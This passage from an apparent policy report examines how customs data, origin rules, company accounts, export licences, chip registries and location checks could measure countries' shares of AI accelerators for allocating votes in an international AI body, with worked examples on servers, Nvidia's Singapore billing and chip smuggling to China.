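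These limits come from administrative choices, and governments can change them. USITC's *484(f) Committee* describes how three American agencies add and remove ten-digit codes to meet the needs of trade data users. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* lists their changes for July 2025, which include separate codes for certified organic Robusta coffee and other Robusta. American statistics can therefore distinguish two kinds of Robusta bean, but not a gaming PC from a rack with 72 accelerators. A new code would help with American imports, but for a vote base, other countries would have to adopt the same definition.

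Counting units is no better, because the value of a unit can change. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) uses census data on digital processing units imported from Mexico. From 2019 to 2025 the number of units fell by 9%, but their average value grew about three-and-a-half-fold. CCIA, an American technology industry group that opposes tariffs on servers, concludes that servers have become more expensive and that the United States is not importing more of them.

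A shift to larger machines would explain the figures at least as well. A rack with 18 computing trays can count as one unit in customs data, and so can a gaming PC. If buyers switched from ordinary servers to large racks, the number of units would fall even as the number of processors rose. The rise in value per unit reflects some mixture of higher prices and bigger machines, and the published totals do not show how much of each.

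### Packaging or wafer fabrication

Importers also have to declare where a chip comes from, and for many years American customs could treat the country where it was packaged as its origin. The U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling *19 U.S.C. 1304; semiconductor devices; 19 CFR 134.46;may mislead or deceive* cites a 1980 decision that assembling and encapsulating imported silicon chips was a substantial transformation, because the chips had no functional use before that step. The agency applied that decision and named the Asian country of assembly as the origin.

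More recent rulings tend to assign origin to the country where the chip was fabricated. U.S. Customs and Border Protection decided that a company's chips fabricated in South Korea and packaged in China or Taiwan remained Korean, because the wafers already contained the complete circuits. The agency also ruled that a chip with circuits made in Singapore, packaging done in China and software loaded in Korea got its identity from the work in Singapore. The 2025 AMD ruling follows the same reasoning.

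China took a similar position in April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States. The China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that the location of wafer fabrication determines the origin of an integrated circuit. Its notice, reported in *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), recommends declaring the fab's location whether or not the chip has been packaged. The association is state-backed, as Chen notes in the *South China Morning Post*, and was explaining existing customs rules.

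The legal test in those rules is a change in the first four digits of the HS code, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China’s Semiconductor Market*. A blank silicon wafer prepared for electronics falls under 3818. Fabrication turns it into a wafer of finished circuits, which falls under 8542, and that code doesn't change when a plant cuts and packages the wafer.

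AMD's supply chain shows how much this matters:

| Fabricated in | Packaged in | Origin by packaging | Origin by fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Malaysia | Malaysia | Taiwan |
| Taiwan | China | China | Taiwan |
| United States | Malaysia | Malaysia | United States |

Under China's tariffs on American goods, the rule helped companies that designed chips in the United States but had them made in Taiwan, and it hurt companies with American fabs. Chen reports that observers expected the rule to help Chinese foundries, which make chips for other companies.

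Fabrication would also be a steadier basis for votes than packaging, because a company can't move a fab nearly as quickly as it can switch packaging sites. AMD told American customs that it packages in China, Malaysia or Taiwan, depending on which has spare capacity. Under a packaging rule, one company's scheduling decision could shift trade between those three countries' totals.

Under the fabrication rule, a finished chip takes the origin of its fab, but an officer inspecting a sealed chip would usually need the manufacturer's documents to establish where the wafer came from. The ruling also leaves open which origin applies when a chip combines dies (individual pieces of silicon) from different countries. This could happen with AMD's processors, which combine two kinds of die, because the company uses fabs in both Taiwan and the United States. A similar question arises whenever an accelerator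 has a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory.

### A rack with two origins

Servers are harder to assign to a country than chips, because one machine can have different origins for different legal purposes. The importer of a GB300 server rack planned to bring finished computing trays from Taiwan to Mexico and assemble them there with parts from China, Taiwan and Vietnam. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that this assembly would not substantially transform the trays, which do the essential processing, so the rack counts as Taiwanese for additional duties aimed at particular countries.

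Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the same rack counts as a North American product. It would apparently have failed the ordinary test, because the trays and the rack share the code 8471.50, but an exception treats any digital processing unit under that code as originating in North America if it arrives from a member country. A tally of preferential claims would therefore credit Mexico with a machine whose origin is Taiwan under another part of the same ruling.

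The share of work done in a country does not by itself determine a product's legal origin. In *Modification of NY N303338, dated March 20, 2019; Section 301 Measures*, a ruling on an empty server cabinet, Mexican parts and labour made up 60% of the finished product, but US customs still found that the cabinet came from China.

Assembly sometimes changes a server's origin. PolicyRisk's *Feds Rule FLY Server Gets Final Makeover in USA* (2025) summarizes a decision that one server's last substantial transformation took place in the United States. The deciding agency judges each case on all the evidence, so a commodity body that adopted the American test would need either someone to make thousands of such judgements or a list of fixed rules to replace them.

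### What the 2026 chip tariff records

Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25% US duty on certain advanced chips and products that contain them from 15 January. The duty was aimed at a few accelerators, but these share HS codes with other products, so the tariff adds a technical test to identify them.

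The test applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The annex, reproduced by Gomsa (2026), uses a measure called total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. It also sets limits on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. A product pays the duty if its main chip falls within either of these ranges:

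| Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |

Nvidia rates its H200 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance score of about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* gives two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

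Importers report semiconductor products under special headings set out in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *GUIDANCE*. One heading covers products subject to the duty, another covers products outside the technical ranges, and seven more cover exempt uses, including use in data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. American customs should therefore have a record of H200 servers and their declared uses, which ordinary trade data lack.

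Customs data would still give a poor count of accelerators. The newer chips in the GB300 rack are far too fast for either of the performance ranges subject to the 25% duty, so the rack belongs under the same zero-duty heading as a gaming PC. An importer whose chips do fall within a range can avoid the duty by claiming an exempt use, so the declared uses need checking too.

*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 while paying little if any of the duty. Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centres. The duty's narrow ranges probably explain much of it too, because importers would owe nothing on machines with newer chips even without the exemption.

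The rules may soon change. The proclamation mentioned a second phase with broader tariffs and called for an update from the commerce secretary on data-centre chips by 1 July. The government had not published one by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). In September the secretary said that companies producing in the United States would pay no duties and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). In October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review. On 26 November, An Young-guk (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times* that a separate set of tariffs on countries with excess industrial capacity excluded semiconductors and IT equipment.

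A broad tariff would make customs officers look more closely at chips, which would improve the records. It would also give importers a reason to misstate who made a chip and where.

### One server, five allocations

Suppose an American company buys a server for $400,000. A fab in Taiwan makes the processors for the server's accelerators. Another Taiwanese plant packages them with Korean memory, and a third builds them into computing trays. A factory in Mexico puts the trays into the finished server, as in the GB300 ruling. A trading office in Singapore buys the server for $392,000 and invoices the American company for $400,000, but a truck takes the server directly from Mexico to the United States.

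The prices are invented, but the breakdown allows for a chip designer with a high profit margin:

| Contribution | Country | Value ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and the designer's profit | United States | 200,000 |
| Wafer fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | 60,000 |
| Building the computing trays | Taiwan | 12,000 |
| Memory | South Korea | 60,000 |
| Other parts | China and Vietnam | 40,000 |
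| Assembly and testing | Mexico | 20,000 |
| Trading office's margin | Singapore | 8,000 |
| Total | | 400,000 |

A commodity body could credit the server's whole value to the country that fabricated its main processors, the country that worked on it last, or the country that sent the invoice. It could also divide the value by what each country added. The last column below instead adds up every export made during production, as a simple total of customs figures would.

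| Country | Fabrication | Last processing | Value added | Invoice | All exports added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 100% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 40% |
| Mexico | 0% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 48% |
| Singapore | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| United States | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| South Korea | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 7% |
| China and Vietnam | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

Taiwan's share can range from zero to 100 percent depending on the rule used, even if no document is false. Forged coffee certificates never shifted votes on anything like this scale, so the choice of rule would matter far more than the accuracy of the returns.

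The last column counts some of the value several times. Korea exports $60,000 of memory to Taiwan. Taiwan exports trays to Mexico for $332,000, which includes the value of the Korean memory and the American design. China and Vietnam export $40,000 of parts, and Mexico exports the server for $392,000. These exports total $824,000, more than twice the price of the server. Re-exports cause a milder form of this problem for coffee, but it would affect nearly every shipment of chips.

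Customs records cannot show value added, which avoids double counting and looks like the fairest measure. A declaration gives the price of the tray but not the designer's share of it. The designer's location also depends partly on accounting. If the American company held its patents in an Irish subsidiary, half of the server's value might be attributed to Ireland, even though the chips' route would be the same.

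Price changes would also shift the shares, even if no country made more chips. If memory doubled in price and the buyer paid the difference, South Korea's share of the value added would rise from 15% to 26% and Taiwan's would fall from 18% to 16%.

The fabrication rule is simpler, but it leaves out the memory. A body could instead credit each chip's value to the country where it was fabricated and exclude everything else. The processors, including their design, account for $260,000 and the memory for $60,000, so Taiwan would get 81% and South Korea 19%. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it requires separate prices for components that crossed the Mexican border as one product.

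The example would also create discrepancies in mirror statistics. If the American importer declared the server as Taiwanese, the United States would record $400,000 of imports from Taiwan, although Taiwan had recorded its export as going to Mexico. Mexico would have recorded an export to the United States that did not appear in American imports from Mexico. Both gaps would be large even though nobody had misreported anything.

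Mexico exported $82.9 billion of computer servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026), and the United States took 93.9% of such exports over the year to June. If Mexican plants added 5% of the value, as in the example, they contributed about $4 billion, but a last-processing rule would credit Mexico with the full $82.9 billion.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

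Nvidia's accounts contain a close parallel to the Singapore invoice in the example. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, the company broke down its revenue of $130.5 billion by customers' billing address. Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, but shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that the goods almost always went elsewhere.

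At least $21 billion of sales therefore had a Singapore billing address but were shipped elsewhere. If 1,000 importers' votes were divided in proportion to the company's sales, Singapore would get about 180 by billing address and fewer than 20 by shipping destination. Multinational companies often pay bills through a regional office, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But it makes company revenue by country a bad substitute for trade figures, even though such revenue data is easy to find and looks precise.

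The same report combined Hong Kong with mainland China, so it could not show how much Hong Kong passed on. Hong Kong's own statistics are more useful because, as Ferrantino and Wang found, they record both the origin and the destination of re-exports. A researcher can therefore trace Taiwanese processors through Hong Kong to the mainland. But code 8542.31 covers every type of processor, so a surge could as easily consist of phone chips as accelerators.

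Singapore's export figures are harder to interpret because the country has fabs as well as warehouses. Its processor exports may be local production or re-exports, and a commodity body would need separate figures for each. The United States may also become a re-exporter of the chips it taxes. Under the January proclamation, importers cannot claim the refund that is often available when goods leave again, so they pay the full 25% on H200s brought in for resale abroad unless an exemption applies. Those chips would count as American imports and then as American re-exports.

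### Accelerators diverted to China

American export controls give traders a strong reason to hide where accelerators go. As with coffee sold to non-members, a shipment may reach its declared destination and then be sent on to another country. A server exported to Malaysia and then smuggled into China can leave matching records in the exporting country and Malaysia, but no record in China.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this kind of trade to the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement after long denials. His statement is good evidence because Nvidia had strong reasons to keep denying the smuggling.

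Nvidia chips can be shipped inside computers, so a search of trade data for diverted accelerators needs to cover servers under HS heading 8471 as well as loose chips under heading 8542.

The testimony was much less informative about particular shipments. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Huang had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

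*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and told senators that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through it. This is partly convincing, because other companies build and resell the servers. But Nvidia knew enough about one customer to stop supplying it, so it had evidence that no customs service could have found in trade statistics. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's correspondence with Nvidia about Megaspeed, which could add to that evidence.

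Court cases show more clearly how false records arise. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators. The participants falsified shipping papers to misclassify the goods and hide who would receive them. Such exports would enter the statistics under the wrong code, the wrong destination or both. Singapore prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The government valued the transactions at $390 million and said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but it did not yet know whether they had stayed there.

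Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an illustrative $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, or 2.7% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025.

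If 1,000 votes were divided among importing countries in proportion to their purchases of Nvidia's products, China would have lost about 27 votes to the countries falsely declared as destinations. The loss would have been two votes if 10,000 chips were smuggled and about 57 if 300,000 were. Customs data cannot narrow this range much, because successful smuggling leaves little trace in them. Smuggling would distort exporters' votes less, since a Taiwanese chip openly exported from Taiwan still counts as Taiwanese wherever it ends up.

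In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued rules that require fabs to vet new customers and report more about those that might divert chips. The rules, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), rely on factory records instead of customs declarations.

Some Chinese companies can also use accelerators without importing them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman refers to reports that Chinese developers work remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If a Malaysian data centre imports a server and rents it to a Chinese developer, Malaysia's import figure is correct but doesn't show who uses the server. A body that allocated votes by use, as the Tin Council did for consumers,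 would have to decide whether to count the server's chips for Malaysia or China, and would need the data centre's customer records to apply that decision.

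## Factory, sales and chip-level records as evidence for voting shares

Packaging plants record how many accelerators they ship, designers record how many they sell, and data centre operators record how many they are running. These figures could fill many of the gaps in customs data, but private companies hold most of the figures and have no duty to share them with a commodity body. The published proposals for an international AI body offer little guidance on which records to use, because they mostly use chips to set limits on members, not to allocate votes.

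### Votes in the existing proposals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete voting scheme for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founding countries 15% between them, and countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, though companies that bought some would get no votes.

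Under Forethought's proposal, founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the project's receipts would prove each founder's share. Chips matter only in choosing the founders. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to improve the chances of China joining. If votes were allocated by chip fabrication, Taiwan would probably have the most, so a body that wanted this rule would first have to decide whether to admit Taiwan.

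Other proposals set thresholds for *compute*, the processing power available for AI. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100 chip and defines a "covered chip cluster" as anything above 16 units, which is about two ordinary eight-chip servers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes similar thresholds for the compute used in training.

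*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists an international chip registry among the ways to make compute visible, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a consortium to regulate and track compute. Neither paper appears to make chips the basis for votes, and neither specifies what evidence would prove a country's share.

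Anyone drafting a rule for voting shares would first have to decide whether to credit a country for its companies' activities or for activities on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one, but four are on Vietnamese territory, including chip assembly and testing. Company accounts would therefore favour Switzerland, and factory records would favour Vietnam.

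The candidate records differ in what they count and who can see them:

| Record | What it counts | Who holds it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity surveys | Wafers that fabs could process | Industry associations | Mostly subscribers |
| Industry sales statistics | Value of chips sold | Industry associations | Everyone for totals, subscribers for details |
| Company accounts | Revenue | Chip companies | Everyone, if the company is listed |
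| Foundry output | Wafers and packages made | Foundries | The foundry and, in part, its customers |
| Export licences | Permission to ship | Governments | Mainly the licensing government |
| Independent estimates | Chips or compute by country or owner | Research groups | Everyone |
| Chip registry | Each chip's owner and location | Nobody yet | Undecided |
| Location checks | Where a working chip is | Operators and chip companies | Operators and some regulators |

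### Capacity and output at the factory

SEMI, a trade association for suppliers to chip factories (fabs), sells a database of fabs and their monthly capacity in wafers. A fab is hard to hide, so the survey should find nearly all the large ones. But a fab may produce less than its capacity, and a wafer of simple car chips counts the same as a wafer of accelerator processors. A government that wanted votes could also count a fab before it was working, or keep counting an idle one. Capacity surveys might be useful for catching a country that claimed more output than its fabs could produce.

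Foundries have much better figures. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most advanced processors, knows how many wafers it processed for each customer but doesn't publish the numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much of three scarce inputs each leading AI chip designer used from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025: advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. The three estimates can be checked against each other because they should imply similar numbers of chips. If a designer seems to have bought memory for a million accelerators but packaging for only half a million, either it has stockpiled memory or the estimates are wrong.

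Converting a wafer count into a chip count requires the *yield*, the share of dies that work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and each accelerator needs two working dies. The wafers make 18,000 accelerators at a yield of 60% and 24,000 at 80%. Foundries guard their yields closely, and one that misreported its yield could change its country's recorded output by a third without changing the wafer count.

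A foundry may also be wrong about who its customer is. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in breach of American rules. A mistake about the customer would not affect votes based on where chips are made, because the dies were still made in Taiwan, but votes based on the customer's nationality would be wrong by the number of dies TSMC had credited to front companies.

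### From revenue to chips

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, collects sales figures from chip companies and publishes totals by product type and broad region. These totals cover far more of the industry than any one company's accounts, but a figure for "Asia Pacific" can't be used to set a single country's voting share. The place of sale is also a poor guide to where chips end up. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States takes about a quarter of the world's chips, yet the country recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrived inside finished products.

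Audited accounts are the most reliable of these records for what they measure, because a company that inflated its revenue would face its auditors, its shareholders and probably a court. But votes would be based on the number of chips, and estimating that from revenue takes a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It divides this among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an assumed price.

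For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, this method attributes about $126 billion to sales through October 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that comes to 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it comes to 5 million. Both prices are plausible. Nvidia's chief executive has given totals that allow a check:

| Chips sold through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference |
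|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +7.5% |
| Blackwell, the next generation | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Total | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The total looks accurate because the two errors nearly cancel out. They don't cancel if votes depend on compute, since the model is about 7% too low when each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s. The official figure also needed interpretation, because Jensen Huang said six million Blackwells, counting the two dies in each package separately. A voting rule that counted "chips" without defining the term could double a country's total.

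In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own accelerators, called TPUs, it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. Even an exact count of sales would not show where the chips were, as Nvidia's Singapore billing illustrates.

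### Licences for chips that may not ship

Export licences seem the closest equivalent to coffee certificates because they name the product, quantity, buyer and destination, and a government has checked them. But a licensed shipment may never take place, and licences cover only chips and destinations that need permission. A chip that an American company installs in Texas, for example, needs no export licence.

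Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Beijing had allowed some into the mainland but had not approved imports on a large scale. A count of American approvals might credit those chips to mainland China, while a count of installed chips would leave them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI compute ever sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. If a body had allocated 1,000 votes in proportion to that stock, each vote would have represented about 15,000 H100-equivalents, and the chips in Hong Kong would have been worth some 40 votes. They would be worth fewer today because the stock has grown.

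After the first export, the licensing government usually loses track of the chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that controls exports, had no reliable way to know where chips went next. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes a notification requirement for AI chip exports. Notifications would be better evidence for voting shares than licences because they could cover chips that need no licence, but they would still record only the first buyer unless resellers also had to report.

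### Estimates of who has the chips

Epoch AI has also tried to estimate national shares directly. It starts from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and then adds domestic production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the American share was 78% for the first half of 2026 alone.

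Earlier estimates are similar for the United States but not for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% of the performance in its database and China 15%. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also uses 75% for the United States. These estimates may share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

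Suppose a body divided 1,000 votes by compute, with no basic votes and the coffee agreement's two-thirds limit. The United States would have 666 votes on any of these figures, much as the EU does in coffee, and the other members would share 334. If the American share of compute were 72%, China would get about 119 votes with 10% of the world's compute and about 179 with 15%. So the uncertainty would affect almost only the votes of the smaller holders, for whom the evidence is worst. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

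One difficulty is deciding which chips count as China's. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* counts only hardware that physically entered the country. Both approaches are reasonable, but they would produce very different voting shares. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership, while its separate *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the compute that leading developers use, much of which belongs to others.

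Rapid growth makes it harder to base voting shares on these records. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 62% of a four-year total, compared with about a quarter in coffee, so averaging would do little to dilute a mistake in that year's data. The latest year has also had the fewest late corrections. Older data would be safer but badly out of date.

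These estimates have one advantage over government returns because the researchers have no votes to gain. Once votes depended on the estimates, however, companies and governments would have a reason to disclose information that helped their own side. Much of the evidence comes from company statements and press reports, and a research group can't compel anyone to show it their records.

### A register of serial numbers

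A registry would replace estimates with a list of chips and their owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which data centre operators register the chips they own and where they are, and update the entry when they sell one. The paper rates this idea as highly feasible within a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking chips from fabrication, with a unique number for each advanced chip and a record of every transfer until the chip is destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that also includes declared uses and audits by certified third parties.

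More ambitious schemes would have chips report their own activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. A body could allocate votes without most of these mechanisms. If it gives credit for installed chips, it has to know that a chip exists, roughly how powerful it is and which country it is in, but not what model the chip is training.

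These schemes are meant to catch owners who hide chips, and a registry suits that purpose because evading it takes so much effort. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), an evader would need to smuggle or fabricate unregistered chips on a large scale. If chips carried votes, operators would also have a reason to overstate their holdings. An operator might register a broken chip, or one that had already left the country, and a friendly government might not look closely. A registry for votes would therefore need to check that listed chips are present and working, as well as search for unlisted ones.

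### What location checks can prove

Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined five ways to check where a chip is: visits by inspectors, mailing chips in for inspection, video, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise said in an interview that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Only physical inspection and one kind of geolocation met all four criteria. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than geolocation in any of them.

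The geolocation method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the response arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Oslo, the owner would have to copy the secret key that the chip uses to sign its responses and put it on a machine in Oslo. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips protect such a key well enough.

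CSET puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Norway from Brazil. It is less useful in some places where the answer would matter a good deal, such as Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, which are separated by a narrow strait, or Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which share a border.

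On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by October 2025. The software relies on signed reports that only the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips support, and Nvidia has not announced a start date.

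The proposed Chip Security Act would go further and require a security mechanism on advanced chips that leave the United States or move between other countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could accept periodic inspections, among other methods. In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. The version introduced in 2025 would also have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

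The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia seems to have said privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

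The law would be of limited use to a voting body. It would not cover chips installed in the United States, where most of the compute is. It is also meant to detect chips that have gone to prohibited destinations, so a chip moved from Germany to France would still pass the check, even though the move would change both countries' votes.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not show who uses it. As with servers rented out remotely, this affects voting shares only if the voting rule gives credit for use.

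### Compared with the coffee certificate

In the quota years, the coffee system combined five functions that the chip records have only in pieces:

| Function | Coffee under quotas | Nearest equivalent for accelerators | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Certificate number and bag mark | Serial number, sometimes with a secret key | A shared list of numbers |
| Approved issuer | Certifying agency approved by the ICO | Manufacturer | Any body with the power to approve it |
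| Second official's validation | Customs seal | Independent auditor | An accreditation system |
| Surrender on arrival | Customs kept the original certificate | Registration by the data centre | A duty to register |
| Central matching | Certificate copies compared in London | Central registry | The registry |

A chip's identifier is harder to forge than a coffee bag's, because anyone could print a number on a bag, but a forger can't easily give a fake chip a working key. Issuing identifiers should also be simpler for chips, since a handful of packaging plants produce most accelerators.

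The second official is harder to find. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests that private auditors could carry out checks for BIS, but nobody has set up a system to accredit them. Avellar thinks such checks could later serve international agreements. The auditors would then need a different employer, because an auditor who answered to the American government would have much the same conflict of interest as a coffee agency that answered to the exporter's government.

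Surrendering certificates on arrival doesn't carry over well from coffee to chips. A chip might work for five years and change owners twice, so its record has to stay open, more like a car's registration. Owners would also need a reason to take part. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests requiring chips to prove their location in order to work, which would be a stronger version of refusing uncertified coffee. It would also be much harder to persuade the countries that depend on the chips to accept this requirement.

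### An illustrative record for one accelerator

The following record is an illustration. Nobody keeps one like it, and the chip is imaginary.

| Stage | Entry | Who enters it | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging in Taiwan | Serial number, fab, performance of 2.5 H100-equivalents | Packaging plant | Auditor who compares good chips and rejects with the wafers received |
| Server assembly in Mexico | Number of the server that contains it | Server maker | Buyer |
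| Shipment to Norway | Export and import declaration numbers | Exporter | Norwegian customs |
| Installation near Oslo, 1 July | Owner and site | Operator | Timed, signed reply from the chip |
| Sale to a Brazilian company, 31 March | End of the Norwegian entry | Seller | Buyer |
| Installation in São Paulo, 1 May | New owner and site | New operator | Timed, signed reply from the chip |
| Scrapping | Date of destruction | Recycler | Auditor |

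If votes depended on where a chip was fabricated, Taiwan would get 2.5 units in the year the plant packaged the chip, and the later entries would not matter. If they depended on where it was installed, Norway would get 1.25 units for the half-year to December and about 0.6 for the next three months. No country would get any for April, when the chip was in a crate, and Brazil would get about 1.7 for the rest of that year. Counting by the month would stop countries from gaining votes by borrowing chips for a census day.

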